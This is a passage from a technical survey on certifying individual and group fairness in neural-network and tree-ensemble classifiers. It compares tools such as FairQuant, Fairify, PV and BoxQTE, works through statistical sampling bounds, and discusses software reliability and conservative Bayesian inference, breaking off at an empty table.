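If it used only these numbers, the final score could be as low as 0.2 × 2 − 1.8 = −1.4, but that would require one applicant to have no experience in the first neuron and five years in the second. The formulas account for both neurons receiving the same applicant's data and give a range from −0.2 to 2.64. For men the range is −0.8 to 2.37. Both ranges contain zero, so the domain as a whole is undecided.

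FairQuant then chooses which attribute to split. One extra interview point can change the final score by up to 0.6, and one extra year by up to 0.24. Multiplying these by the attributes' widths, 4 points and 5 years, gives 2.4 and 1.2, so FairQuant splits the interview score. For applicants with a 4 or a 5, the range is now 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men, and everyone gets a positive answer. This region holds 12 of the 30 pairs, which makes the certified share 40%. The next split separates score 3 from scores 1 and 2. FairQuant proves the six pairs with score 3 fair, which adds another 20%.

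The example is small enough to check the 12 remaining pairs by hand. The network treats 6 of them consistently. In the other 6, the woman gets a positive answer and the man a negative one, although in one of these the man's score is exactly zero, which only just counts as negative. The true violation rate is therefore 20%. The proven upper bound on this rate is 60% after the first split and 40% after the second. More splitting could lower the bound to 20% but no further.

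The certified share is never higher than the true share of fair cases, because the calculated ranges always contain the real scores.

### FairQuant and Fairify on the same networks

Kim and colleagues compared their tool with Fairify (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), the verifier that Zhang and Sun used on untrained networks. Fairify divides the domain into a fixed number of parts before checking any of them. Within a small part, many neurons are always off, and removing them leaves a smaller network for the solver. Fairify then labels each part "certified", "counterexample" or "unknown". If time runs short, it can also remove neurons that were off in nearly all simulations but may not always be off. The resulting proof covers only the reduced network, and Biswas and Rajan note that a developer can deploy that network instead of the original.

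Of the 32 networks, 25 came from the Fairify project, and Kim and colleagues trained the other 7 on COMPAS data. Each tool had 30 minutes per network. The table gives the lowest and highest shares for each dataset.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | Left undecided by FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 1.0% to 77.3% | 83.7% to 96.4% | 3.6% to 16.3% |
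| German Credit, age | 5 | 0% to 99.0% | 32.7% to 99.8% | 0.2% to 67.3% |
| Census income, gender | 12 | 0% to 0.6% | 19.1% to 91.1% | 8.9% to 80.9% |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 0% to 80.0% | 97.3% to 98.2% | 0% |

FairQuant finished 27 of the networks in under a minute and took 8 minutes on the slowest. Fairify took about half an hour on most of them and found a violating pair in only 20. On the three COMPAS networks with the most neurons, Fairify ran out of time or memory before checking a single part.

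The comparison of shares puts Fairify at a slight disadvantage because its developers did not design it to measure them. Kim and colleagues calculated its percentages from its verdicts. If a part contains even one violating pair, none of that part counts towards Fairify's share, however many fair pairs it contains, whereas FairQuant can split the region and certify some of the rest.

Two of the five German Credit networks have certified shares above 99%. They are also the least accurate, at 71% and 69%, so they too may assign nearly everyone to the same class.

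### Why a count of violating pairs says so little

The German Credit network GC-3 shows how misleading a count of certified parts can be. Its domain contains over 435 trillion possible individuals, or about 217 trillion pairs who differ only in age group. Fairify divided this domain into 201 parts, found a violating pair in 194, certified 6 (2.98%) and could not settle the last one. The run took 8 minutes, so the time limit did not stop Fairify from certifying more.

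Fairify found violations by GC-3 in 194 of the 201 parts of the domain, but it stops searching a part as soon as it finds one violating pair. The 194 pairs it found make up less than a trillionth of the domain. On this evidence, GC-3's violation rate could be anything from almost zero to about 97%.

FairQuant certified 58.44% of the same domain and left 41.55% undecided, so the violation rate is at most about 42%, which is a much better bound. FairQuant also found 25,963 violating pairs, more than 130 times as many as Fairify, but this number depends on a stopping rule as well. Once a region is the result of 15 splits, FairQuant tests up to 10 random pairs in it. If one is a violation, the tool adds one to its count, stops splitting and leaves the region undecided. If none is, it keeps splitting, up to a limit of 20 splits.

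After 15 splits, a region of GC-3's domain still holds more than six billion pairs. The one violation FairQuant records there could be the only one or one of billions. All 25,963 recorded violations prove only that at least one pair in about eight billion violates the rule, and FairQuant reports a falsified share of 0%. Finding another million violating pairs would barely raise the proven share. Narrowing the gap requires either resolving whole regions or drawing a random sample from the undecided part and accepting a statistical estimate.

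In the COMPAS networks, FairQuant found only 11 to 17 violating pairs each, yet here it determined the violation rate exactly. For the smallest network it certified 97.27% of the domain, falsified 2.72% and left nothing undecided. (The shares fall just short of 100% because of rounding.)

The likely reason is that the domain is tiny. It appears to contain 625 pairs, because 17 violating pairs are 2.72% of 625 and the counts and shares for the other six networks fit the same total. About ten splits can then isolate a single pair, for which the calculated score is exact. In GC-3's domain, a region still holds about 200 million pairs after the maximum of 20 splits.

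FairQuant resolved a COMPAS network with 10,000 neurons in 101 seconds, but if there are only 625 pairs, running the network 1,250 times would give the same answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that FairQuant could handle such a large network with more input attributes.

### Possible applicants and real ones

These percentages give equal weight to every combination of attributes on a uniform grid. Almost none of the 435 trillion individuals in GC-3's domain corresponds to anyone in the German Credit data, and many probably have combinations of attributes that no real person has. The share of the lender's customers who are safe from inconsistent treatment could therefore be much higher or lower than the certified 58%.

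In the hiring example, the network violates the rule for 4 of the 6 pairs with an interview score of 1 and for 2 of the 6 pairs with a score of 2. Suppose that 5% of real applicants score 1, another 5% score 2, the other 90% score 3 or more, and experience is evenly spread at every score. The violation rate is then

0.05 × 4/6 + 0.05 × 2/6 = 5%,

and the two splits described above certify 90% of applicants instead of 60%. If half of all applicants score 1 and the other half score 2, the violation rate is 50% and the same two splits certify nobody. The network and its six violating pairs are the same in both cases.

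Kim and colleagues assume a uniform population but write that their method extends easily to others. The calculation does extend easily, because it only requires adding up the probability of each region instead of its size. Finding those probabilities is harder, because they depend on how often attributes occur together. For example, a lender who multiplied separate probabilities for age and length of employment would give too much weight to young applicants with long careers.

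Even with equal weighting, the share depends on how a region's size is measured. The formula in the *FairQuant* paper multiplies the widths of the attribute ranges. For the region with interview scores 4 and 5, this gives 25%, because the step from 4 to 5 is one of the four steps between 1 and 5. The paper's worked example counts pairs instead and gets 40%, which is correct when scores are whole numbers.

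### Bounds that close in on a probability

Some methods make the distribution part of the problem from the start. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, present an algorithm called PV for bounding the probability *p* that a network satisfies some condition when its input comes from a stated distribution. "Branch and bound" is the general name for splitting a problem into parts and calculating bounds for each. At every stage, PV has

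*P*(regions proved to satisfy the condition) ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *P*(regions proved to violate it).

At first no region is resolved, so the bounds on *p* are 0% and 100%. If PV proves that regions with a total probability of 70% satisfy the condition and that regions with a total probability of 5% violate it, *p* lies between 70% and 95%. If further splitting adds 12 percentage points to the satisfying regions and 8 to the violating ones, the bounds become 82% and 87%. The gap between the bounds can never widen, because a resolved region stays resolved.

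PV can work on the most probable unresolved regions first, as these can close the gap fastest. It can also handle an attribute with no upper limit, such as income, by splitting the unlimited region at higher and higher values until the remainder is too improbable to matter. The main restriction is that PV must be able to calculate the exact probability of a box-shaped region. Many distributions allow this, including Bayesian networks, which can represent how one attribute depends on another.

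Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. One condition is that the true value does not lie exactly on the threshold. If *p* is exactly 80% and the claim is that *p* is at least 80%, the lower bound may approach 80% forever without reaching it.

Their main fairness example is demographic parity, a form of group fairness. It requires a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least some fraction, often 0.8, of an advantaged group's rate. Suppose PV has shown that the network approves between 40% and 50% of women and between 45% and 55% of men. The ratio of the two rates could be as low as 40/55, or 0.73, so the result is inconclusive. Once the bounds narrow to 44% to 46% for women and 49% to 51% for men, the ratio is at least 44/51, or 0.86, and the proof succeeds.

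Boetius and colleagues consider the exact form of individual fairness too easy to satisfy, but their algorithm seems general enough to measure it. The input would be a random applicant's attributes other than the protected one, and the condition would be that two copies of the network, given different values of the protected attribute, output the same class.

An earlier tool, FairSquare, also divides the domain into boxes and adds up their probabilities, but it refines the boxes with a solver, which is slow. PV uses faster bound calculations and processes many boxes at once. It took less than a minute on problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for the tool SpaceScanner. The general problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula,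 so no such method will work on every network.

Boetius and colleagues prefer these bounds to statistical ones in high-risk applications because the bounds hold with absolute certainty. This is truer of the mathematics than of the program, PV, because computers round the numbers they add, and the researchers acknowledge that PV doesn't yet allow for rounding errors in its probabilities.

### Exact shares for tree ensembles

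The boundary between a network's classes usually runs at a slant through the domain. If the attributes are continuous, a finite number of boxes can't follow it exactly, and a thin undecided strip remains. Tree ensembles, which are popular for tabular data such as loan applications, avoid this problem. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the attributes and outputs a number. The most common kind of ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and gives a positive answer if the total is above zero.

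Each question compares one attribute with a fixed value, so the trees divide the domain into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same total. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives a loan example with three trees that have 3, 4 and 2 end points, and so 24 combinations. One combination covers applicants under 50 with incomes from 300 to 600 and either of two race categories. Their total is 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 2.27, so the model approves them with a confidence of 0.91.

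Their tool, BoxQTE, uses a solver to find two boxes with different classes where an applicant in the first has a similar counterpart in the second. It then calculates exactly which part of the first box contains such applicants. If a user stops it early, it still gives lower and upper bounds on the fair share. For example, if it has finished with boxes that cover 60% of the domain and found violations in 2% of the domain, the fair share is between 58% and 98%. BoxQTE can also apply the tolerance ε and the confidence threshold κ from Athavale and colleagues. With the threshold, it measures the share only among applicants for whom the model's confidence exceeds κ.

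Zhao and colleagues ran 25 tests on five datasets, 20 for fairness and 5 for robustness, with a limit of 10 minutes each. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 and took 131 seconds on average. They also made three versions of FairQuant's approach for trees, which finished 5, 9 and 6 of the tests. None finished any of the 15 tests with a tolerance above zero.

They criticize the older approach for giving only a lower bound on the fair share. FairQuant's falsified share also provides an upper bound, but that share was 0% for all 25 networks outside COMPAS, so the criticism is reasonable in practice.

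Ensemble size also limits BoxQTE, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with it. The ensembles in these tests had 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, and the law school tests with a tolerance already took about nine of the ten minutes allowed.

BoxQTE gives exact rates, so one can compare them directly with counts of violations. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomly sampled up to a million inputs from the violating regions BoxQTE had found, and gave four existing testing tools an hour each to search for violations.

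| Classifier and protected attribute | Exact violation rate | Violations drawn from BoxQTE's regions | Violations found by the four testing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 12 to 1,930 |
| German Credit, gender | 2.19% | 999,997 | 649 to 142,362 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.46% | 8,118 | 113 to 3,793 |

BoxQTE's two German Credit counts are almost equal, but one rate is about 50 times the other. COMPAS has a far smaller count than German Credit and age, but a much higher rate. The four testing tools also gave widely different results for the same classifier.

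In three cases, BoxQTE proved in less than a tenth of a second that the violation rate was exactly zero. These were the census income classifier for race and for gender, and the law school classifier for gender. Presumably none of the trees splits on those attributes. The four testing tools also found no violations in these cases, but this is much weaker evidence than a proof. On the law school data, two of them found no violations in an hour for a second protected attribute, even though the true violation rate was 0.09%.

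## Estimating the violation rate from random samples

The two testing tools found no violation in an hour on the law school data, but this result doesn't support any bound on the violation rate, because such tools usually steer towards promising cases instead of drawing them at random. At the true rate of 0.09%, about 3,300 random draws would have had a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Random sampling requires no access to the network's weights, so it works for any classifier a tester can run.

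### A sample without violations

Let *p* be the violation rate under a stated distribution. A random pair satisfies the rule with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent pairs all satisfy it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were 1%, the chance of 299 clean draws in a row would be 0.99 to the power 299, which is just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 clean draws can therefore rule out rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence. More generally, let α be the chance of a false bound that the tester accepts. The largest rate that the tester can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, so the bound is

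*p* ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

Solving for *n* instead gives the number of clean draws needed for a chosen bound, *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

| Bound on the violation rate | Draws at 95% confidence | Draws at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

At 95% confidence, the bound after *n* draws is roughly 3/*n*, so a bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many draws. Raising the confidence to 99.9% for the same bound takes only 2.3 times as many. Three million runs of a small network are quick, but three million hours of operation would take more than 300 years.

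### A sample with violations

Suppose that *k* of the *n* draws are violations. The exact binomial bound is the rate at which a sample with *k* or fewer violations would have probability α. It is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = α, with the sum running from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* draws out of *n*. For *k* = 0 only the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ remains, which is the case above. For other values a statistics program can solve the equation. With 2,995 draws and 95% confidence, the results are:

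| Violations found | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

One violation refutes the deterministic claim but only raises the bound on the rate from 0.10% to 0.16%. A tester has to plan for 4,742 draws to allow one violation and still claim a bound of 0.1%. The same formula seems to explain the 9,230 calibration inputs in the object-detection work by Tumlin and colleagues, because it gives exactly that number for a rate of 0.1% at 99.9% confidence with one violation allowed.

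Many verification methods use the Chernoff bound instead. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) gives a form in which the number of violations falls short of its expected value *np* by a fraction *t* or more with probability at most exp(−*npt*²/2). A clean sample has no violations, so *t* = 1 and the probability is at most exp(−*np*/2). A tester using this bound would need 5,992 clean draws to bound the violation rate at 0.1%, twice as many as necessary. The Chernoff bound is convenient in proofs, but the exact bound is better for an actual count.

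### What the bound assumes

The derivation multiplies the probabilities of separate draws, so the draws have to be independent. If a tester makes 2,995 test cases by slightly altering ten real applicants, the sample may contain little more information than ten draws, which support a bound of only 26% when none of them is a violation.

The samples must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. Blohm assumes this distribution is fixed, but the tester doesn't have to know it. For example, a lender can sample its own application records without a formula for their distribution, though the result holds only if future applicants resemble past ones.

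A third assumption is that the classifier stays the same. If a lender finds a violation and retrains the network until the same 2,995 pairs show none, it has fitted the network to the test and needs a fresh sample for a new bound.

Finally, the tester has to choose the test before seeing the results. Suppose the true rate is just over 0.1%. A tester who plans 2,995 draws and accepts only a sample with no violations will wrongly claim a rate below 0.1% about 5% of the time. If the tester instead responds to exactly one violation by continuing to 4,742 draws, and makes the claim if no more appear, the chance of a false claim rises to about 7.6%. Either sample size would keep that chance at about 5% if the tester had committed in advance to it and to the number of violations allowed.

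Choosing the rule afterwards causes the same problem. If a tester checks 1,000 rules on one sample of 2,995 draws, and the network violates each rule at a rate of 0.1%, about 50 rules will still show no violations. The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of rules. To claim with 95% confidence that every rule with no violations in the sample has a rate below 0.1%, the tester then needs 9,899 draws, about 3.3 times as many as for a single rule.

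Blohm extends this to classes with infinitely many rules, such as every possible setting of a numerical threshold. The sample size then depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, but not on the system under test. This dimension measures how many different ways the class's rules can divide up a set of points. One large enough sample covers the whole class, so the tester can pick a rule after seeing the data, as long as the class was fixed beforehand.

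### Sampling what a proof left undecided

Sampling can also cover the part of the domain that a proof leaves undecided. On the German Credit network GC-3, FairQuant left 41.55% of the domain undecided. Only this part needs sampling, because the proof has ruled out violations in the rest.

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that a tester draws 2,995 pairs uniformly from the undecided regions and finds no violation. The rate in those regions is then at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, and the rate in the whole domain is at most

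0.4155 × 0.1% ≈ 0.042%.

To reach the same bound without the proof, the tester would need about 7,200 clean draws from the whole domain. The reduction in draws grows as the undecided share shrinks. With 1% undecided, the tester would need about a hundredth as many draws as without the proof. The confidence stays at 95% because the proof adds no statistical uncertainty.

A clean sample from GC-3 is very unlikely in practice. Kim and colleagues tested up to ten random pairs per undecided region, at five levels of splitting, and recorded 25,963 violating pairs, which allows a rough estimate of the violation rate.

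Ten random pairs from a region with violation rate *q* include a violation with probability at most 10*q*. There are at most 2¹⁵ regions after 15 splits, 2¹⁶ after 16, and so on, or about a million across the five levels. If the regions at each level are about equal in size, the expected number of recorded violations is at most about 10 million times the overall rate. At a rate of 0.042%, we would expect no more than about 4,200. Since 25,963 were recorded, the rate is probably at least about 0.26%.

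At that rate, 2,995 draws from the undecided regions would contain about 18 violations. If a tester found 20, the binomial bound would be 0.97% for those regions and 0.40% for the whole domain, which is still about a hundred times lower than the 42% from the proof alone. All these figures use the uniform measure.

### Verdicts with a small chance of being wrong

The methods so far support claims that allow some violations. Sampling can also support a claim that allows none, such as "no input in this region changes the class", if the assessor accepts a small chance that the claim is false. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) takes this approach with a method called PT-LiRPA.

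LiRPA is a family of verifiers that use straight-line bounds, like the triangle described earlier, which depend on the range of inputs a neuron can receive. An ordinary verifier calculates safe ranges, but these often become much too wide in deep layers. PT-LiRPA draws random inputs from the region, runs the network on them, and records the lowest and highest values that reach each neuron. This takes less than a second even with 350,000 samples, and the narrower ranges make a proof easier to complete.

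However, sampling can miss the extremes. A range that is too narrow makes the verifier unsound, because the straight lines may then exclude something the real network does. One version of the method allows this for a small fraction of inputs and uses the zero-failure formula to choose the sample size.

The main version widens each range by a margin estimated from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. If each end of a neuron's range is wrong with probability at most *p*, all the ranges in a network with *m* neurons are right with probability at least 1 − 2*mp*. The target in the experiments is at least 99%.

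In tests on image classifiers, with ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by CROWN, an ordinary LiRPA verifier. It also certified changes up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN, another probabilistic verifier, and up to 2.26 times as large as randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. Randomized smoothing did better on one of the seven networks.

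In a further test on problems from an international verification competition, Marzari and colleagues added the method to α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers:

| Benchmark | Properties | Undecided without sampling | Undecided with sampling | Time without sampling | Time with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| TLL networks | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR bias field | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
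| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

Sampling settled eight more properties, all with the verdict "safe". The method is most useful in these cases, but the ordinary verifier can't confirm the answers.

The 99% is the chance that a "safe" verdict is right, not a share of inputs. If the verdict is right, the region contains no violations, but if it is wrong, the region could contain any number of them. A lender that obtained 1,000 such verdicts, each with a 1% chance of error, should expect about ten to be wrong and wouldn't know which.

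The 99% is also open to doubt, because PT-LiRPA's margin relies on a large-sample approximation and on assumptions about how the extreme values behave. The binomial bound, by contrast, is exact for any sample size. In the paper's toy example, one neuron's true range is −5 to 7, but the estimated range after 10,000 samples and the added margin is −5.02 to 6.99, which excludes the highest values. The final bounds on the network's output were still correct because the straight-line approximation leaves some slack.

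With 1,024 neurons, an overall confidence of 99% requires *p* to be at most about five in a million. But in a test on a network at least that large, the method's bounds became looser than the ordinary verifier's once *p* fell below 0.5%, so the reported gains are hard to reconcile with a true 99% guarantee. The tool also samples again whenever it splits a region, and each new set of ranges adds another chance of error. For both reasons, the 99% is probably best treated as a nominal figure.

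### Learning regions from samples

A related tool, RF-ProVe, looks for regions in which a network gives a particular output. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025, for AAAI 2026) describes it as an alternative for networks that are too hard for exact methods.

RF-ProVe draws 20,000 random inputs, runs the network on them, and trains a collection of decision trees to predict which inputs give the desired output. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box of inputs. The tool keeps the boxes in which every training example had the desired output, then tests them on fresh random inputs and accepts a box only if all of these also give that output. The zero-failure formula determines how many fresh inputs are needed. The experiments required 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of a box gives the wrong output, which takes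 1,379 inputs.

The fresh draws matter because the tool chose the boxes because they looked clean. In an experiment on Dubinsrejoin, a control task from aerospace research, fresh draws reduced the error in the accepted boxes from 3.43% to 0.3%. On another task, Lunarlander, they reduced it from 3.54% to 0.3%.

PREMAP, a tool that proves every box correct, needed 1,002 boxes and 656 seconds to cover 78.7% of the desired region for Dubinsrejoin. RF-ProVe covered 90.1% with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, both tools used 15 boxes, but RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds and PREMAP took 12.8. A small error may be acceptable to an engineer who wants to see where a controller misbehaves, but someone who treats each box as free of violations would be relying on a guarantee that RF-ProVe doesn't provide.

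The statistical argument has two gaps. First, the 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, and the paper's estimate of under 1.5 million draws for 1,024 boxes does not correct for testing so many. Dividing α by 1,024 would double the draws per box to 2,761. Second, the algorithm skips the fresh test if a box already contains enough training examples, although those examples helped to determine the box. The measured errors nevertheless stayed below 0.5% in all four tasks.

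### When the assumed distribution is wrong

A bound for one distribution can also give a bound for a similar one. If no kind of pair is more than *c* times as common among real applicants as in the sampled distribution, the violation rate among real applicants is at most *c* times the rate in the sampled distribution.

The hiring example reaches this limit. In the population where everyone scored 1 or 2, those scores were 2.5 times as common as under the uniform measure, and the violation rate was also 2.5 times as high (50% instead of 20%).

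This argument gives no useful bound for GC-3, because the uniform measure covers so many pairs that an ordinary type of applicant could be billions of times as common among the lender's customers as under that measure. Multiplying 0.042% by such a factor gives a bound far above 100%. The lender would do better to draw past applicants at random, change the protected attribute of each, and compare the classes assigned before and after the change. This doesn't require knowing who would have repaid, so the sample can include people the lender refused.

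Future applicants may still differ from past ones. Wicker, Piratia and Weller addressed this in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) by proving a bound for a family of distributions. For each person, they consider the largest difference between the network's output for that person and its output for anyone similar. The network satisfies distributional individual fairness if the average of these differences stays below a stated limit for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance γ of the data. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average amount by which people's attributes must change to turn one distribution into the other.

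Suppose there are four applicants, each with a difference of 0.02, and γ allows an average income change of £1,000. All four incomes could rise by £1,000, or one could rise by £4,000 while the other three stay the same. If the first change raises every difference to 0.03, the average difference is 0.03. If the second raises one applicant's difference to 0.10, the average is (0.10 + 3 × 0.02)/4 = 0.04. A certificate has to cover the worst population that γ allows.

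Finding the worst case exactly is NP-hard, so Wicker and colleagues calculate an upper bound. They enclose everyone similar to a given applicant in a box and pass the box through the network, which takes as much computation as two ordinary runs. To allow for a change in the applicant, they enlarge the box instead of moving it. They then look for the way to divide the permitted change among applicants that produces the highest average.

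The proof bounds only the average difference, so individual differences can be larger. If the average is at most 0.04, as many as 40% of people could still have a difference of 0.10. Near the boundary between approval and refusal, a tiny difference can change the class. The proof also uses the observed data, so a small dataset adds sampling error. Someone also has to decide how large γ should be.

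Wicker and colleagues argued that earlier global methods could handle only a few dozen hidden neurons, partly because they also covered absurd cases, such as a three-year-old billionaire who wants a business loan. FairQuant and TwoSafe have since produced global results for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, although some of those domains were small. Certified shares under the uniform measure still include absurd cases.

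### When the requirement is itself about rates

Group fairness, unlike individual fairness, is a rule about rates from the start. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, use the condition

|P(*Y* = *l* | *F* = *f*₁) − P(*Y* = *l* | *F* = *f*₂)| ≤ ξ,

where *Y* is the predicted class, *l* is any one of the classes, *F* is the protected attribute with values *f*₁ and *f*₂, and ξ is a tolerance. In their example, the shares of men and women whom a network predicts to earn over $50,000 may differ by at most 0.1. No single pair of people can refute this. If the shares are 30% for men and 24% for women, the network satisfies the rule even if it treats many individual pairs inconsistently.

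To check the rule, Sun and colleagues sample inputs and build a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability for each step between them. The simplest chain goes from a start state to "male" or "female" and then to one of the two predictions. They keep sampling until the estimated probabilities meet a chosen accuracy and confidence. If the network fails the rule, a more detailed chain with states for hidden neurons can help show which neurons contribute most to the gap.

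For the income network, they report 2,850 draws for an accuracy of 0.005 at 95% confidence. This seems too few unless the predicted shares are close to 0% or 100%. With half the draws for each sex and shares of around 20%, the usual margin of error is about 2 percentage points for each share and 3 for the difference. A measured gap of 5 points would then be enough to conclude that the true gap is within the 10-point limit, but a measured gap of 8 points would not.

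The choice of distribution matters even more for group fairness than for individual fairness. Sun and colleagues sample uniformly by default and use the actual distribution if a user provides it. If a tester draws every attribute independently, men and women in the sample have the same employment histories on average. A network that penalizes gaps in employment but ignores sex then appears to treat both groups equally, even if such gaps are much more common among real women. A group fairness test can detect this discrimination only if the sample preserves the connection between sex and employment history, as a random sample of real applicants would.

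## Evidence from systems in use

A classifier's decisions in service concern the people who actually apply, whereas a sample of past applicants may not resemble future ones. Engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile. If a lender's network handles 2,995 applications without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives a failure rate of 0.1% or less with 95% confidence, the same result as for 2,995 test cases without a failure.

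The formula's assumptions apply here too, and someone also has to notice failures. A log without complaints may still contain many wrong decisions, such as loans refused to people who would have repaid them.

The usual measure for a system that acts only when called on, such as a loan classifier or a reactor's emergency shutdown, is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a single call. For a system in continuous control, such as flight software, the usual measure is the failure rate per hour.

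### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for its most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from any given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

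If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of *T* hours without one is *e*^(−λ*T*), and the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence becomes

*T* ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ.

For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, *T* is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years of continuous operation.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli make the same point with a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

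Butler and Finelli examined whether a developer could reach the required reliability faster by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the trend. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

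Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so fixing each one helps less. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

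Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Measuring joint failures directly would take as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

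The argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement takes 1.14 million years of testing for a system with ten inputs per second, but 32 years for one input per hour and 16 days for one per month. Butler and Finelli set aside systems with few inputs because such systems are rarely real-time. They also warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

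### Fleets and prior evidence

One reply to the 1993 argument is that fleets accumulate hours in parallel. A million devices that each run for an hour a day reach 3 billion hours in a little over eight years. Aircraft fleets are much smaller. The 10% figure from Littlewood and Strigini implies that their 1,000 aircraft fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. Even if none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 30 times the required rate, and the aircraft would be retiring by the time it was established.

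A fleet's users also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the true rate were 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit, the fleet would have about 30 catastrophic failures in 3 billion hours.

Less demanding targets can be met. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that one can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. It adds that developers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures but finds the bound too high for systems like avionics.

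The other reply is that Bayesian inference can combine an operating record with earlier evidence. Developers have usually tested a system, and perhaps proved some of its properties, before anyone uses it.

### Starting from the worst compatible prior

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. But few assessors could defend a complete prior. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that convenient choices, such as treating all rates as equally likely, add unjustified assumptions. When a system has had few or no failures, these assumptions can make the result dangerously optimistic.

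In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor commits only to a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose a lender's assessor makes this statement about the violation rate *p*, where θ (90%) is the assessor's initial belief and ε (0.01%) is the rate that belief concerns. The assessor wants to claim that *p* is at most *r* (0.1%). The network then handles *n* random pairs without a violation.

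The worst prior makes the clean record as uninformative as possible. It places the whole 90% at exactly 0.01%, the rate in the favourable range that is least likely to produce a clean record. It places the other 10% just above 0.1%, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. Bayes' rule then gives

P(*p* ≤ *r* | *n* clean pairs) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *r*)ⁿ].

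For *n* = 1,000, the two terms are 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037. The assessor can therefore be at least 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or 96%, sure of the claim. The table shows how this confidence depends on the initial belief.

| Initial belief that *p* ≤ 0.01% | Belief that *p* ≤ 0.1% after 1,000 clean pairs | After 3,000 | Clean pairs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
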